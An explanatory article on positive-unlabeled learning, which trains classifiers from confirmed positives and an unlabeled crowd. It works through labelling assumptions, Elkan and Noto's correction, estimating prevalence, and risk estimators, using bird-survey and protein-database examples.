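# What a classifier learns when trained only on confirmed positives and an unlabeled crowd

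## What are positive-unlabeled data, and where do they come from?

In positive-unlabeled data, some cases are confirmed positives and nobody has checked the rest. On a map of bird sightings, for example, each dot marks a place where somebody saw the species, but a blank area could mean either that the bird does not live there or that nobody looked. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning means training a two-class classifier (a model that sorts cases into positives and negatives) on such data.

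eBird, a project to which birdwatchers submit checklists from their outings, asks each observer whether the list includes every species they could detect and identify. If it does not, a missing Wood Thrush may mean that the observer found none or that the observer did not record it. If it does, analysts can fill in a zero, although eBird's guide for analysts still prefers the word "non-detection" to "absence", since a bird can be present and escape notice. Observers also tend to go out near home, along roads and in places with a reputation for wildlife. A download for the US state of Georgia from October 2023 contained 41,432 Wood Thrush records and 1,120,132 checklists. The ratio is a little under 4 percent, but it is no estimate of how much of Georgia the thrush occupies: it pools winter lists with summer ones and incomplete lists with complete ones, and it leaves out every place that no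 birdwatcher visited.

Databases in molecular biology have the same gap. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) wanted to build a classifier that would find proteins missing from TCDB, a specialised database of over 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. They remark that a biologist asked for examples of proteins outside the class can only answer "all other proteins". They drew 4,906 records at random from SwissProt, a general protein database, excluding those already in TCDB. Their group had checked these records by hand in earlier work, so they knew that 348 of them, about 7 percent, belonged in TCDB.

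The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) describes many more sources. Medical records list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but rarely the ones a patient doesn't have, and many people with diabetes are undiagnosed. An online shop has records of what its customers bought, but a customer who didn't buy a television may dislike it or already own one. In questionnaires about stigmatised habits, the unlabeled cases look like negatives. Some smokers deny that they smoke, so a "no" is better treated as a missing answer. The paper cites research in which the underestimate from such denials reached 47 percent.

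### Notation

Three symbols describe each case. The features, x, are the recorded facts a model can use, such as the forest cover and rainfall at a site. The true class, y, is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The label indicator, s, is 1 if somebody has confirmed and recorded the case as positive, and 0 otherwise. The analyst sees x and s for every case but knows y only where s = 1. The cases with s = 0 are the unlabeled crowd, which ecologists call the background.

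Elkan and Noto write the one certain fact about such data as

p(s = 1 | x, y = 0) = 0.

This equation means that a negative is never labeled, so every labeled case is positive, while an unlabeled case may be either. Real records sometimes break this rule, as when a birdwatcher mistakes another thrush for a Wood Thrush, but PU learning assumes it holds.

Prevalence, π = p(y = 1), is the share of true positives in the population. Machine-learning papers call it the class prior. If a bird nests in 40 of the 200 woods in a county, its prevalence among those woods is 0.2. The labelling probability, or propensity score, is the chance that somebody found and labelled a true positive with features x:

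e(x) = p(s = 1 | x, y = 1).

The average of e(x) over all the positives is c = p(s = 1 | y = 1), the share of positives that are labeled. Suppose the species lives in 40 woods and birdwatchers have recorded it in 10 of them. Then c is 0.25, even though e(x) may be close to 1 for a wood beside a car park and close to 0 for one a day's walk from the road.

### How positives come by their labels

An analyst cannot tell from x and s alone whether an unlabeled case is negative or a positive that everyone missed. The analyst therefore has to make an assumption about the labelling, and two such assumptions are standard.

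Under the assumption that positives are selected completely at random, every true positive had the same chance of being labelled, so e(x) equals the constant c. For example, suppose a clinic has correctly diagnosed all its diabetic patients, but a computer fault then erases the diagnosis field in a random four-fifths of all its records. Any remaining diabetes diagnosis is correct, but an empty field may belong to a healthy patient or to a diabetic whose diagnosis was erased. Every diabetic, old or young, had a one-in-five chance of keeping the diagnosis in their record. The labelled positives are therefore a representative sample of all positives, and a simple correction turns the output of an ordinary classifier into the probability that a case is positive. Bekker and Davis attribute the assumption's popularity to this convenience, since it lets people use standard learning methods with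 small changes.

The weaker assumption, selected at random, allows the chance of a label to vary as long as it depends only on the recorded features x. Whether somebody clicks on an advertisement that interests them depends partly on its position on the page, which a website can record. In Bekker and Davis's other example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on income and on how bad the symptoms are. The assumption holds there only if the records include both, because otherwise two patients with identical x can have different chances of a diagnosis.

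Both names borrow from statisticians' terms for missing data, which can mislead. A value is "missing completely at random" when its absence has nothing to do with the value itself. In PU data, every negative and some of the positives lack a class label, so whether the label is missing depends heavily on the class. The randomness in both assumptions applies only to which positives are labeled.

### One sample or two

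The positives and the crowd can come from one sample or two. In the single-sample design, an analyst draws one sample from the population, someone labels some of its positives, and the rest of the sample is the crowd. Advertising data arise this way because users click on only some of the advertisements that interest them. In the two-sample design, the analyst takes positives from one source and draws the crowd separately from the whole population. For instance, to predict social class from health records, a researcher might gather positives from health centres in wealthy neighbourhoods and a crowd from health centres picked at random.

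Suppose an analyst samples ten woodland sites, A to J, from the many in a region. For the two-sample design, a museum's records add two more sites, K and L, where a collector once took a specimen.

| Site | Forest cover (x) | Bird present (y, hidden for the crowd) | Role in the single-sample design | Role in the two-sample design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | labelled | crowd |
| B | 90% | 1 | crowd | crowd |
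| C | 80% | 0 | crowd | crowd |
| D | 75% | 1 | labelled | crowd |
| E | 60% | 1 | crowd | crowd |
| F | 50% | 0 | crowd | crowd |
| G | 40% | 0 | crowd | crowd |
| H | 30% | 0 | crowd | crowd |
| I | 20% | 0 | crowd | crowd |
| J | 5% | 0 | crowd | crowd |
| K | 85% | 1 | not drawn | labelled |
| L | 70% | 1 | not drawn | labelled |

The bird lives at four of the ten sites, so π is 0.4. In the single-sample design A and D leave the crowd once birdwatchers report them. Eight sites remain and the bird lives at two, which is 25 percent. In the two-sample design all ten sites stay in the crowd and the share of positives is 40 percent, the same as in the population. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the general formula for the share of positives left in a single-sample crowd:

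(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ).

With c = 0.5 and π = 0.4 this is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

This difference matters because many training methods build π into the quantity they minimise and assume that the crowd is representative of the population. When trained on a single-sample crowd, such a method subtracts the wrong number of hidden positives. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to compare PU methods and found that those designed for two samples lost a good deal of accuracy when trained on single-sample data without adjustment. Most earlier comparisons had used single-sample data for every method, which put the two-sample ones at a disadvantage.

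The designs also differ in what can be learned from the number of labels. In the single sample, two of the ten sites are labeled, and this fraction, 0.2, estimates the product cπ. Knowing either c or π is then enough to work out the other, but separating them from the data alone takes further assumptions. In the two-sample design, the museum could have supplied two hundred sites instead of two. The ratio of labeled to unlabeled cases therefore depends on the size of the museum's collection and how much data the analyst wanted, and carries no information about prevalence. Bekker and Davis, who call the designs the single-training-set and case-control scenarios, advise readers to check which one a result or software package assumes.

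### Supervised and one-class learning

In ordinary supervised learning, the training set contains confirmed examples of both classes, and a classifier fitted to it estimates p(y = 1 | x) directly. Semi-supervised learning adds unlabeled cases to labeled examples of every class. With PU data, the simplest approach is to run the ordinary procedure with s in place of y, so that the classifier learns to distinguish labeled positives from unlabeled cases. This positive-versus-unlabeled classifier, g(x), estimates p(s = 1 | x), the probability that a case is labeled.

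People who build databases of facts sometimes treat every statement missing from the database as false, which Bekker and Davis call the closed-world assumption. People who make this assumption and people who don't can train the same g(x) but interpret its output differently. Ecologists have had a similar dispute over terminology. The term "pseudo-absence" suggests that the species is missing from the unlabeled sites, whereas Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009), in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, hold that background sites are meant to sample the conditions available to the species in the region. Some researchers do choose pseudo-absences by guessing where the species is unlikely to live. The rspatial tutorial *Absence and background points* recommends background points over pseudo-absences because they need fewer assumptions. It also notes that neither can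 replace a real survey with recorded absences, because a survey also establishes where people looked.

One-class classification ignores the crowd and tries to describe the positives alone. Early species maps worked this way: the modeller drew an envelope around the temperatures and rainfall at known sites and marked every place that fell inside it. In the woodland example, sites A and D have 95 and 75 percent forest cover, so a one-class model might describe the bird's habitat as "at least 75 percent forest". If nearly every site in the region were that wooded, forest cover would not help to find the bird, and only the crowd can show whether that is so. Phillips and colleagues report that methods using a background separate occupied from unoccupied sites better than the older envelopes. Elkan and Noto add that estimating the density of positives is very hard when there are many features,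 and that the results of one popular one-class method depend on tuning parameters that nobody knows a good way to set. But using the crowd introduces another problem, because it may differ from the positives in survey effort, meaning how much people looked in each place, as well as in class.

### Measuring a classifier

Most studies of these models report one or more of three measures. One is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model scores sites A to J by forest cover alone. The four occupied and six unoccupied sites make 24 pairs. The model gets 22 of them right, but it ranks C, which has no birds, above D and E, which both have birds, so its AUC is about 0.92.

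Precision and recall need a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of true positives that the model flags. If the model flags every site with at least 85 percent cover, it picks A and B. Both have the bird, so precision is 1, but the model misses two of the four occupied sites, so recall is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 55 percent adds C, D and E, which raises recall to 1 and lowers precision to 0.8.

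All these figures use the hidden column of the table. In the single-sample design, an analyst who treated the labels as the true classes would count B as a false positive and calculate a precision of 0.5 at the higher threshold, half its real value.

### History

*On the Unreported-Profile-is-Negative Assumption for Predictive Cheminformatics* (2017) traces the theory back to Stephen Muggleton, who in 1997 proved a bound on the error of learning from positive data alone. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, defined a formal model of learning from positive and unlabeled examples within the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework. He showed that positive examples do not suffice without extra information about the underlying distribution. Letouzey, Denis and Gilleron (2000), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples*, then designed an algorithm that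 guesses the share of positives. The name "PU learning" dates from the early 2000s, when much of the work concerned sorting documents and web pages. One method hid some labelled documents among the unlabeled ones as "spies", trained a classifier, and took as negatives the unlabeled documents that scored below every spy. In 2002 Bing Liu and colleagues showed that if some rule in the family under study separates the classes perfectly, then with enough data it is safe to choose a rule that accepts every labelled positive and as few unlabeled cases as possible. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) still uses this guarantee. In 2008 Elkan and Noto gave the field its label indicator s and a short proof of how g(x) relates to the true probability under random labelling. Ecologists had meanwhile been working on the same problem with records from museums and herbaria, which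 they called presence-only data. During the 1990s and 2000s they moved from envelopes to models that compare sightings with a background. The two fields were in contact by 2008, when Elkan and Noto contrasted their single-sample design with the two-sample design in a paper on presence-only data by Gill Ward, Trevor Hastie and three co-authors, then in press.

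## What does the model learn if the labelled positives are a random sample?

When every true positive had the same chance c of getting a label, the positive-versus-unlabeled classifier g(x) estimates the true probability of being positive multiplied by c. Elkan and Noto derive this from p(s = 1 | x), the chance that a case with features x carries a label. Negatives never carry one, so a labelled case must be both positive and labelled:

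p(s = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 and s = 1 | x).

The chance of both is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first:

p(s = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x) · p(s = 1 | x, y = 1).

The last factor is the labelling probability e(x). Under random labelling it equals c for every x, so

g(x) = p(s = 1 | x) = c · p(y = 1 | x), and therefore p(y = 1 | x) = g(x) / c.

If e(x) varies from case to case, the final step fails, and g(x) depends on both the chance of being positive and the chance of being found. According to Elkan and Noto, nobody had published this lemma before, perhaps because earlier papers had no separate symbol for the label.

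Suppose a region has 1,200 woods of three kinds, and the kind is the only feature. A bird lives in 240 of them, so its prevalence π is 0.2. Birdwatchers have recorded it in one in five of the occupied woods of each kind, so c is also 0.2. With enough data, g(x) converges to the share of woods of kind x that are labelled.

| Kind of wood | Woods | Occupied | True probability | Labelled | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
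| Old | 200 | 180 | 0.9 | 36 | 0.18 |
| Young | 120 | 60 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.10 |
| Plantation | 880 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Ranking, probabilities and the cutoff

Multiplying every probability by the same constant doesn't change their order, so someone who only wants to send surveyors to the fifty most promising woods can rank them by g(x) without knowing c.

The probabilities themselves are too low. An old wood scores 0.18 when its true chance of holding the bird is 0.9, and no wood can score above c. The usual cutoff of 0.5 would therefore flag nothing in this region. To flag the woods that are more likely occupied than not, the analyst has to use 0.5c, which is 0.10. Bekker and Davis give the general rule that a cutoff of τ on the true probability becomes cτ on g(x).

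Weighted logistic regression, an older method, gives the labelled cases and the crowd equal total weight, then keeps the cutoff at 0.5. Bekker and Davis point out that this is equivalent to a cutoff of cπ on the unweighted g(x). For the 1,200 woods, cπ is 0.04, so the method would flag any kind of wood with a true probability of being positive above 0.2. This cutoff is correct only when half of all cases are positive, though it does no harm if the features separate the classes perfectly.

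The lemma also assumes that the classifier can represent p(s = 1 | x), and ordinary logistic regression often can't. It passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If the true probability follows such a curve, the probability of a label follows one that levels off at c instead of 1. *Different strategies of fitting logistic regression for positive and unlabelled data*, by Teisseyre, Mielniczuk and Łazęcka, proves that fitting the ordinary curve anyway shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor, to at most c times their true size, when the features are normally distributed. The model still ranks examples correctly because the coefficients keep their relative sizes, but dividing its output by c no longer gives exactly the right probability. On nine public datasets, the AUC of this naive model was at most 0.03 below that of a model trained on the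 true classes. Teisseyre and colleagues also fitted a curve that levels off at c, estimating c along with the coefficients, and this came closer to the true-class model's probabilities on most of the datasets.

### When the crowd is a separate sample

The lemma describes the single-sample design. Phillips and colleagues derived a different formula for the two-sample design. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) credits their paper and Elkan and Noto's with relating the two kinds of classifier in positive-unlabeled data.

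Let q be the share of the training set that comes from the positives, for example from a museum's records. The remaining 1 − q is a random draw from the whole population. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a training case with features x came from the museum is

g(x) = q · p(x | y = 1) / [q · p(x | y = 1) + (1 − q) · p(x)].

Dividing top and bottom by q · p(x | y = 1) gives

g(x) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − q)/q) · p(x)/p(x | y = 1)].

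Bayes' rule also turns p(x)/p(x | y = 1) into π/p(y = 1 | x). Writing r for ((1 − q)/q) · π leaves

g(x) = 1 / (1 + r/p(y = 1 | x)).

Suppose the museum has 1,200 records of the bird, drawn at random from the occupied woods, and the analyst uses all 1,200 woods as the crowd. Three quarters of the occupied woods are old, so 900 records come from old woods and 300 from young ones. For old woods, there are 900 records and 200 crowd sites, so the classifier outputs 900/1,100, or 0.82. For young woods, it outputs 300/420, or 0.71. The formula gives the same numbers with q = 0.5 and r = 0.2.

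Old woods still score higher than young ones, but only 1.15 times as high, although they are 1.8 times as likely to hold the bird. Phillips and colleagues warn that the score is "not equal to, or even proportional to" the probability of presence. The cutoff for a true probability of 0.5 is now a score of 0.5/(0.5 + r), or 0.71.

The scores also depend on the size of the museum's collection. With 48 records instead of 1,200, r rises to 5, and the scores fall to 0.15 for old woods and 0.09 for young ones, although the true probabilities are unchanged. The odds, g(x)/(1 − g(x)), stay proportional to the true probability because they equal p(y = 1 | x)/r. With the larger collection they are 4.5 and 2.5, and their ratio is 1.8, the same as the ratio of the true probabilities. To turn the odds into probabilities, an analyst needs r and therefore π, which must come from a source other than the two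 samples. Some researchers who study animals' use of habitat avoid this by assuming that the probability is an exponential function of the features, which makes g(x) exactly logistic. Phillips and colleagues call that approach controversial. They kept the raw score, which is safe for measures that depend only on ranking.

### Estimating c

In the single-sample design, the correction needs a value for c. Elkan and Noto hold back part of the data, train g(x) on the rest, and average its output over the labelled positives they held back. Their justification amounts to taking the lemma and setting p(y = 1 | x) to 1, because the case is labelled:

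g(x) = c · p(y = 1 | x) = c · 1 = c.

A label proves that one case is positive, but p(y = 1 | x) is the share of positives among all cases with the same features. A sighting in one young wood proves that the bird lives there, but the bird is absent from half of the young woods, so a labelled young wood scores 0.10 rather than 0.2. The argument therefore holds only if labelling is random and the features of every positive make it certain that the case is positive.

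Without that condition, the average is c times the mean true probability among the positives. Of the 48 labelled woods, 36 score 0.18 and 12 score 0.10, so the average is 0.16, which is c (0.2) times the mean true probability of an occupied wood (0.8). Prevalence is the labelled share of all woods divided by c. The labelled share is 48/1,200, or 0.04, and dividing it by 0.16 gives 0.25, which is 25 percent higher than the true prevalence of 0.2. The corrected probabilities are too high by the same proportion. Old woods come out at 0.18/0.16, or 1.125, and because a probability can't exceed 1, the analyst should be able to tell that the estimate of c is too low.

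*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) describes the condition as a strong assumption that the two classes do not overlap. Bekker and Davis also list it. Overlap also affects other methods that estimate prevalence from a classifier's scores. In *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020), dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues report that their own method got worse when the classes overlapped heavily. The average over labelled positives is still used to estimate c, sometimes without the caveat. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls it valid because random labelling makes the labelled cases representative of all positives. Random labelling does make them representative, but the average still falls short of c if positives and negatives can look alike.

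Elkan and Noto offer two other estimators. One divides the sum of g(x) over the labelled cases by its sum over all cases, and in the woods it gives 0.16 again. The other takes the highest score anywhere. It gives 0.18, which is closer, and it would be exactly right if some kind of wood always held the bird. But with a real classifier the highest score may be due to chance, and Elkan and Noto prefer the average because it varies less from sample to sample. In a simulation with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, they labelled a fifth of the positives and estimated c at 0.1928 from only 20 held-out labelled cases.

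Teisseyre and colleagues measured the averaging estimator's error on nine datasets where they knew the true classes and hid labels at random. The AUC of a model trained on the true classes shows roughly how much the classes overlap.

| Dataset | AUC with true classes | Mean error in estimated c |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.993 | 0.060 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin diagnostic) | 0.987 | 0.099 |
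| Congressional votes | 0.973 | 0.044 |
| Credit approval | 0.914 | 0.125 |
| Spam | 0.911 | 0.189 |
| Heart disease | 0.879 | 0.138 |
| Adult income | 0.874 | 0.244 |
| Diabetes | 0.821 | 0.234 |
| German credit | 0.740 | 0.287 |

The errors are smallest where the classes separate well and largest where they overlap most, as the derivation predicts. An error of 0.287 in a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 makes the corrected probabilities nearly useless. Estimating c together with the coefficients gave a smaller error on eight of the nine datasets, but that method assumes the true probability has a logistic shape.

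A classifier's output must also be a reasonable probability. Elkan and Noto note that naive Bayes, decision trees and support vector machines often produce scores that aren't reasonable probabilities, and recommend converting them afterwards. One common conversion, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve to the scores. That curve runs up to 1, so it has the same mismatch with a probability that levels off at c.

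### Reweighting the crowd

Instead of correcting the output, an analyst can correct the training data and fit a second classifier. This takes the probability that an unlabeled case is positive, which is lower than p(y = 1 | x) because some of the positives have already left the crowd. By Bayes' rule it is the chance of being positive and missed, divided by the chance of being unlabeled:

w(x) = p(y = 1 | x, s = 0) = (1 − c) · p(y = 1 | x) / (1 − g(x)) = ((1 − c)/c) · g(x)/(1 − g(x)).

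For a young wood, w is 4 × 0.10/0.90, or 0.44, whereas g(x)/c is 0.5. The counts also give 0.44 for w, since 48 of the 108 unlabeled young woods hold the bird.

Elkan and Noto give each labelled case a weight of 1 as a positive. They put each unlabeled case into the training set twice, as a positive with weight w(x) and as a negative with weight 1 − w(x). Earlier weighting methods treated every unlabeled case as a negative and gave them all the same reduced weight. The weights also give an estimate of prevalence, which is correct only if c is correct. In the woods, where c is correct, the 48 labelled cases plus the summed weights of the crowd (144 among old woods and 48 among young ones) make 240, the true number of occupied woods.

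w(x) is also useful for choosing which unlabeled cases to examine. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied which people without a recorded diagnosis of diabetes, kidney disease or anaemia a doctor should test. One of their corrections used w(x) but replaced the constant c with a value that depends on the patient's features, because doctors had not recorded diagnoses at random. With a constant c, w(x) rises whenever g(x) does, so it would pick the same patients as the uncorrected score.

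Another scheme treats the whole crowd as negatives and reweights the labelled cases. In the single-sample version given by Bekker and Davis, each labelled case counts as 1/c positives and 1 − 1/c negatives, and the second weight is negative when c is below 1. With c at 0.2, the 12 labelled young woods count as 60 positives and −48 negatives. The −48 cancels the 48 positives hidden among the 108 unlabeled young woods, leaving 60 positives and 60 negatives, the true split. This scheme needs no first classifier, but some training software can't handle negative weights.

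The two-sample version assumes that the crowd still contains its full share of positives. To use it on a single sample, Wang and colleagues put copies of the labelled cases back into the crowd. On a collection of small photographs with randomly labelled positives, this raised the accuracy of one of the earliest such methods from 80.2 to 85.9 percent. With the same change, the best of the 17 methods they compared reached 87.1 percent. No method was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple ones did well.

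### The protein experiment

Elkan and Noto tested both of their corrections on the protein records. The labelled positives were 2,453 records from TCDB, and the crowd was the SwissProt sample of 4,906 with its 348 hidden positives. They compared four ways of training a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups:

- The ideal method used the true classes, with the 348 hidden positives moved to the positive side.
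- The adjusted method trained on labelled against unlabeled records, converted the scores to probabilities by Platt scaling, and used the cutoff 0.5c.
- The reweighted method used those probabilities to calculate w(x) and then trained a second SVM on the weighted records.
- The biased SVM, the best earlier method, penalised mistakes on labelled records more heavily than mistakes on the crowd. It chose the penalties by trying 620 combinations on validation data.

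Elkan and Noto split the records into ten parts and tested models on each part after training them on the other nine. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | SVMs trained per test part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 96.00% | 0.947 | 0.9912 | 1 |
| Adjusted | 94.97% | 0.931 | 0.9895 | 1 |
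| Reweighted | 95.68% | 0.942 | 0.9899 | 2 |
| Biased SVM | 94.65% | 0.928 | 0.9895 | 621 |

Reweighting recovered most of the F1 score lost to the missing labels. The reweighted method did only slightly better than the biased SVM, but it needed one training run instead of 621. Small differences can still matter to a curator who reads every flagged record. If the curator accepts 100 negatives among those records, the biased SVM misses 9.6 percent of the 2,801 positives and the reweighted method misses 7.6 percent, a difference of 55 proteins.

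The estimates of c were all within 0.15 percent of the true value, 0.876. They were this accurate in large part because the proteins were easy to tell apart (the ideal method had an AUC of 0.99), which meant the positives came close to satisfying the hidden condition. Seven in eight positives also had labels, so the corrected cutoff was 0.44, not far from the ordinary 0.5. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the method when the classes are well separated and few labels are missing, but weak evidence for cases like the woods, where four in five positives have no label.

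Elkan and Noto also acknowledge that they drew the two sets of records separately, so the data followed the two-sample design. The lemma still works if one treats the 7,359 records together as the population. But c and the prevalence of 38 percent then describe that pool, and both depend on how many SwissProt records went into it. With twice as many, c would have been about 0.78. A corrected score of 0.5 means that a record in the pool has an even chance of belonging in TCDB, but a record with the same features picked at random from SwissProt would have a different chance.

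## Can the data show how many of the crowd are positive?

Even when labelling is random, positive-unlabeled data usually fit a range of values for the prevalence π. The true probability, g(x)/c, can't exceed 1, so c must be at least as large as the highest value of g. As a share of the positives, c also can't exceed 1. In the single-sample design π equals the labelled share divided by c, so

p(s = 1) ≤ π ≤ p(s = 1) / max g(x).

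In the region with 1,200 woods, the labelled share is 0.04 and the highest score is 0.18. Prevalence therefore lies between 0.04 and 0.22. Each row of this table describes a region that would produce the same labelled shares:

| Labelling probability c | Occupied old woods (of 200) | Occupied young woods (of 120) | Prevalence π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 24 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 (the truth) | 180 | 60 | 0.20 |
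| 0.18 | 200 | 67 | 0.22 |

A larger sample would measure g more precisely, but it wouldn't rule out any row.

The range is narrow when most positives already have labels. In Elkan and Noto's protein data, a third of the records had labels and c was about 0.88, so prevalence in the pool had to be between 0.33 and about 0.38.

### Why two samples give less

The lower bound disappears in the two-sample design, where the labelled share carries no information about π. The upper bound remains, because the occupied woods of any kind can't outnumber all the woods of that kind:

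π · p(x | y = 1) ≤ p(x), and therefore π ≤ min p(x) / p(x | y = 1).

Old woods supply three quarters of the museum's records but make up only a sixth of the region. Dividing the second share by the first gives 0.22, and the same calculation for young woods gives 0.4. π can't exceed the smaller ratio, so it is again at most 0.22. But it could be tiny, because a random draw of museum records would show the same mix of old and young woods if the bird lived in only nine old woods and three young ones.

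Elkan and Noto wrote that prevalence can be estimated only in the single-sample design, and cited a proof by Ward and colleagues that it "cannot be identified" from two samples. Later researchers nevertheless estimate it from two samples by adding an assumption about the classes. Without one, every value up to the upper bound fits the data, as the museum example shows. The single-sample estimator also needs an extra assumption, because it gives the right c only if every positive's features make its class certain. If that holds, the upper bound equals π in both designs. The advantage of a single sample is the lower bound, which doesn't depend on this assumption.

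### Assumptions that pick out one value

The upper bound equals the true prevalence if some region of feature space contains positives and no negatives. Suppose birdwatchers also note which old woods contain dead trees. The bird lives in all 100 of the old woods with dead trees and in 80 of the 100 without. One in five occupied woods has a label, so the woods with dead trees score 0.20, and the upper bound falls to 0.04/0.20 = 0.2, the true prevalence.

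The labels alone can't confirm that such a region exists. The score would also be 0.20 if the bird lived in half of the woods with dead trees and birdwatchers had found it in two fifths of that half. The analyst needs some other reason to believe that the bird lives in all of these woods, such as knowledge of its nesting habits or a survey of a few of them.

Bekker and Davis list four versions of the assumption, from strongest to weakest:

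- Separable classes: positives and negatives never share the same features.
- Anchor set: certain values of some of the features occur only among positives.
- Positive function: some function of the features, however complicated, picks out a region that holds only positives.
- Irreducibility: the distribution of negatives is not a mixture that contains the distribution of positives.

Irreducibility means that no group of negatives has the same mix of features as the positives. The original woods, without the note on dead trees, don't meet this condition. Of the 960 empty woods, 20 are old and 60 are young. The 20 old ones and about 7 of the young ones have the same three-to-one mix of old to young as the occupied woods, so nobody could tell these 27 from occupied woods by their features. Adding them to the 240 occupied woods gives 267 of the 1,200 woods, or 0.22, which is the upper bound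 on the occupied share.

With continuous features, irreducibility can hold even if no region is purely positive. If the positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap everywhere, but far out on one side almost every case is positive. The ratio p(x)/p(x | y = 1) approaches π in that direction, but few cases lie that far out, so an estimate based on them can be very noisy.

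*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) covers the harder case where both samples are mixtures with unknown shares of positives. This could happen if some of the museum's specimens were misidentified thrushes. Irreducibility must then hold in both directions, so neither class's distribution can be a mixture that includes the other's. The paper also proves that some alternative assumptions are enough to identify the two shares.

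An analyst can also assume a shape for the relation between features and class. With the logistic curve that levels off at c, for instance, the analyst can estimate c from the bend in the curve even if no case is certain to be positive. But this works only for some shapes. If the probability is an exponential function of the features, multiplying it by a constant gives another exponential function, so the analyst still cannot separate c from π. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) replaces the usual straight-line terms with a flexible curve for each feature and proves that the share of positives is still identifiable. According to the paper, some earlier studies assume the share is known, and others invoke an anchor set afterwards to justify an estimate.

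### Estimating prevalence

Partial matching multiplies the distribution of the labelled positives by trial values of π and picks the value that brings the result closest to the distribution of the whole population. Bekker and Davis explain that this overestimates π when the classes overlap, because it also fits the negatives in the overlap. In the woods example, minimising the squared difference gives 0.24, which is impossible because it implies 216 occupied old woods when there are only 200.

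Penalised versions of the method add a penalty to any value that implies more positives than cases. According to *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025), this removes the systematic overestimation, but it does so only if some region is purely positive. In the woods, a strict penalty would lower the estimate to 0.22, still above the true 0.20.

A yes/no rule can also give an estimate. The positives a rule flags can't outnumber all the cases it flags, so π can't exceed the share of the population it flags divided by the share of labelled positives it flags. The rule "flag old woods" flags a sixth of the region and three quarters of the labelled positives, which gives 0.22 again. The analyst looks for the rule with the smallest ratio.

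Ecologists have a similar method for presence-only records. *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* estimates prevalence from "prototypical presence locations", sites where the species is sure to live. Li and colleagues adapted the idea from Elkan and Noto. The classifier's score at such a site depends only on π and the numbers of records and background sites, so the analyst can solve for π. If the old woods in the museum example served as prototypes, their score of 0.82 would give an estimate of 0.22 for π, which is too high because a tenth of those woods are empty.

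With plenty of data, these methods find the upper bound on π, the share of the crowd that is positive, and return it as their estimate of π. When they are wrong, they therefore tend to overestimate, although chance can push an estimate from a small sample either way. Checking a random sample of the crowd avoids the problem because it counts the positives directly.

### Training with a known prevalence

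Many methods build π into the risk, which is the average loss a classifier would incur on new cases. For a yes/no classifier the simplest risk is the error rate. Let FN be the share of positives that it misses and FP the share of negatives that it flags. Then

R = π · FN + (1 − π) · FP.

Without confirmed negatives, nobody can measure FP. In 2014 du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, replaced it with F, the share of the crowd that the classifier flags. Their crowd is a random draw from the whole population, so

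F = π · (1 − FN) + (1 − π) · FP.

Solving this for the last term and substituting it into the risk gives

R = 2π · FN + F − π.

Every quantity on the right side of the equation can be measured except π. A classifier that flags the old woods misses a quarter of the positives and flags a sixth of the crowd, so R is 0.1 + 0.167 − 0.2, or 0.067. The true classes give the same figure, since 60 missed woods and 20 false alarms make 80 errors in 1,200.

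In practice, training software minimises a smoother loss. Write h(x) for the score that the software is training, L(P, +) for its average loss on the labelled positives when their target is "positive", L(P, −) for its average loss on the same cases when their target is "negative", and L(U, −) for its average loss on the crowd when the target is "negative". The general formula is

R(h) = π · L(P, +) + L(U, −) − π · L(P, −).

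The last two terms estimate the loss on the negatives, because the subtraction cancels the part of L(U, −) that comes from hidden positives. The risk estimate is unbiased if π is correct and labelling is random, so it equals the true risk on average over repeated samples.

The shorter formula with 2π holds only for losses whose penalties for the two targets always add up to the same number. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, doesn't meet this condition. Du Plessis and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, with 0 as the positive class and 7 as the negative. When 90 percent of the crowd was positive, the classifier trained with the hinge loss labeled every digit positive, which gave an error rate of about 10 percent. With a loss that met the condition, the error rate was 1.8 percent.

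### The non-negative correction

A flexible model can overfit the unbiased estimate. The difference L(U, −) − π · L(P, −) represents a loss on negatives, so its true value is never below zero, but its estimate from a finite sample can be. A large neural network can memorise the labelled positives, giving them high scores and everything else low scores. L(P, +) and L(U, −) then approach zero while L(P, −) becomes large. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, the estimated risk can fall as low as −π, which is below the zero risk of a perfect classifier, even though the network classifies new positives as negatives.

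Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, stopped the difference from falling below zero:

R(h) = π · L(P, +) + max{0, L(U, −) − π · L(P, −)}.

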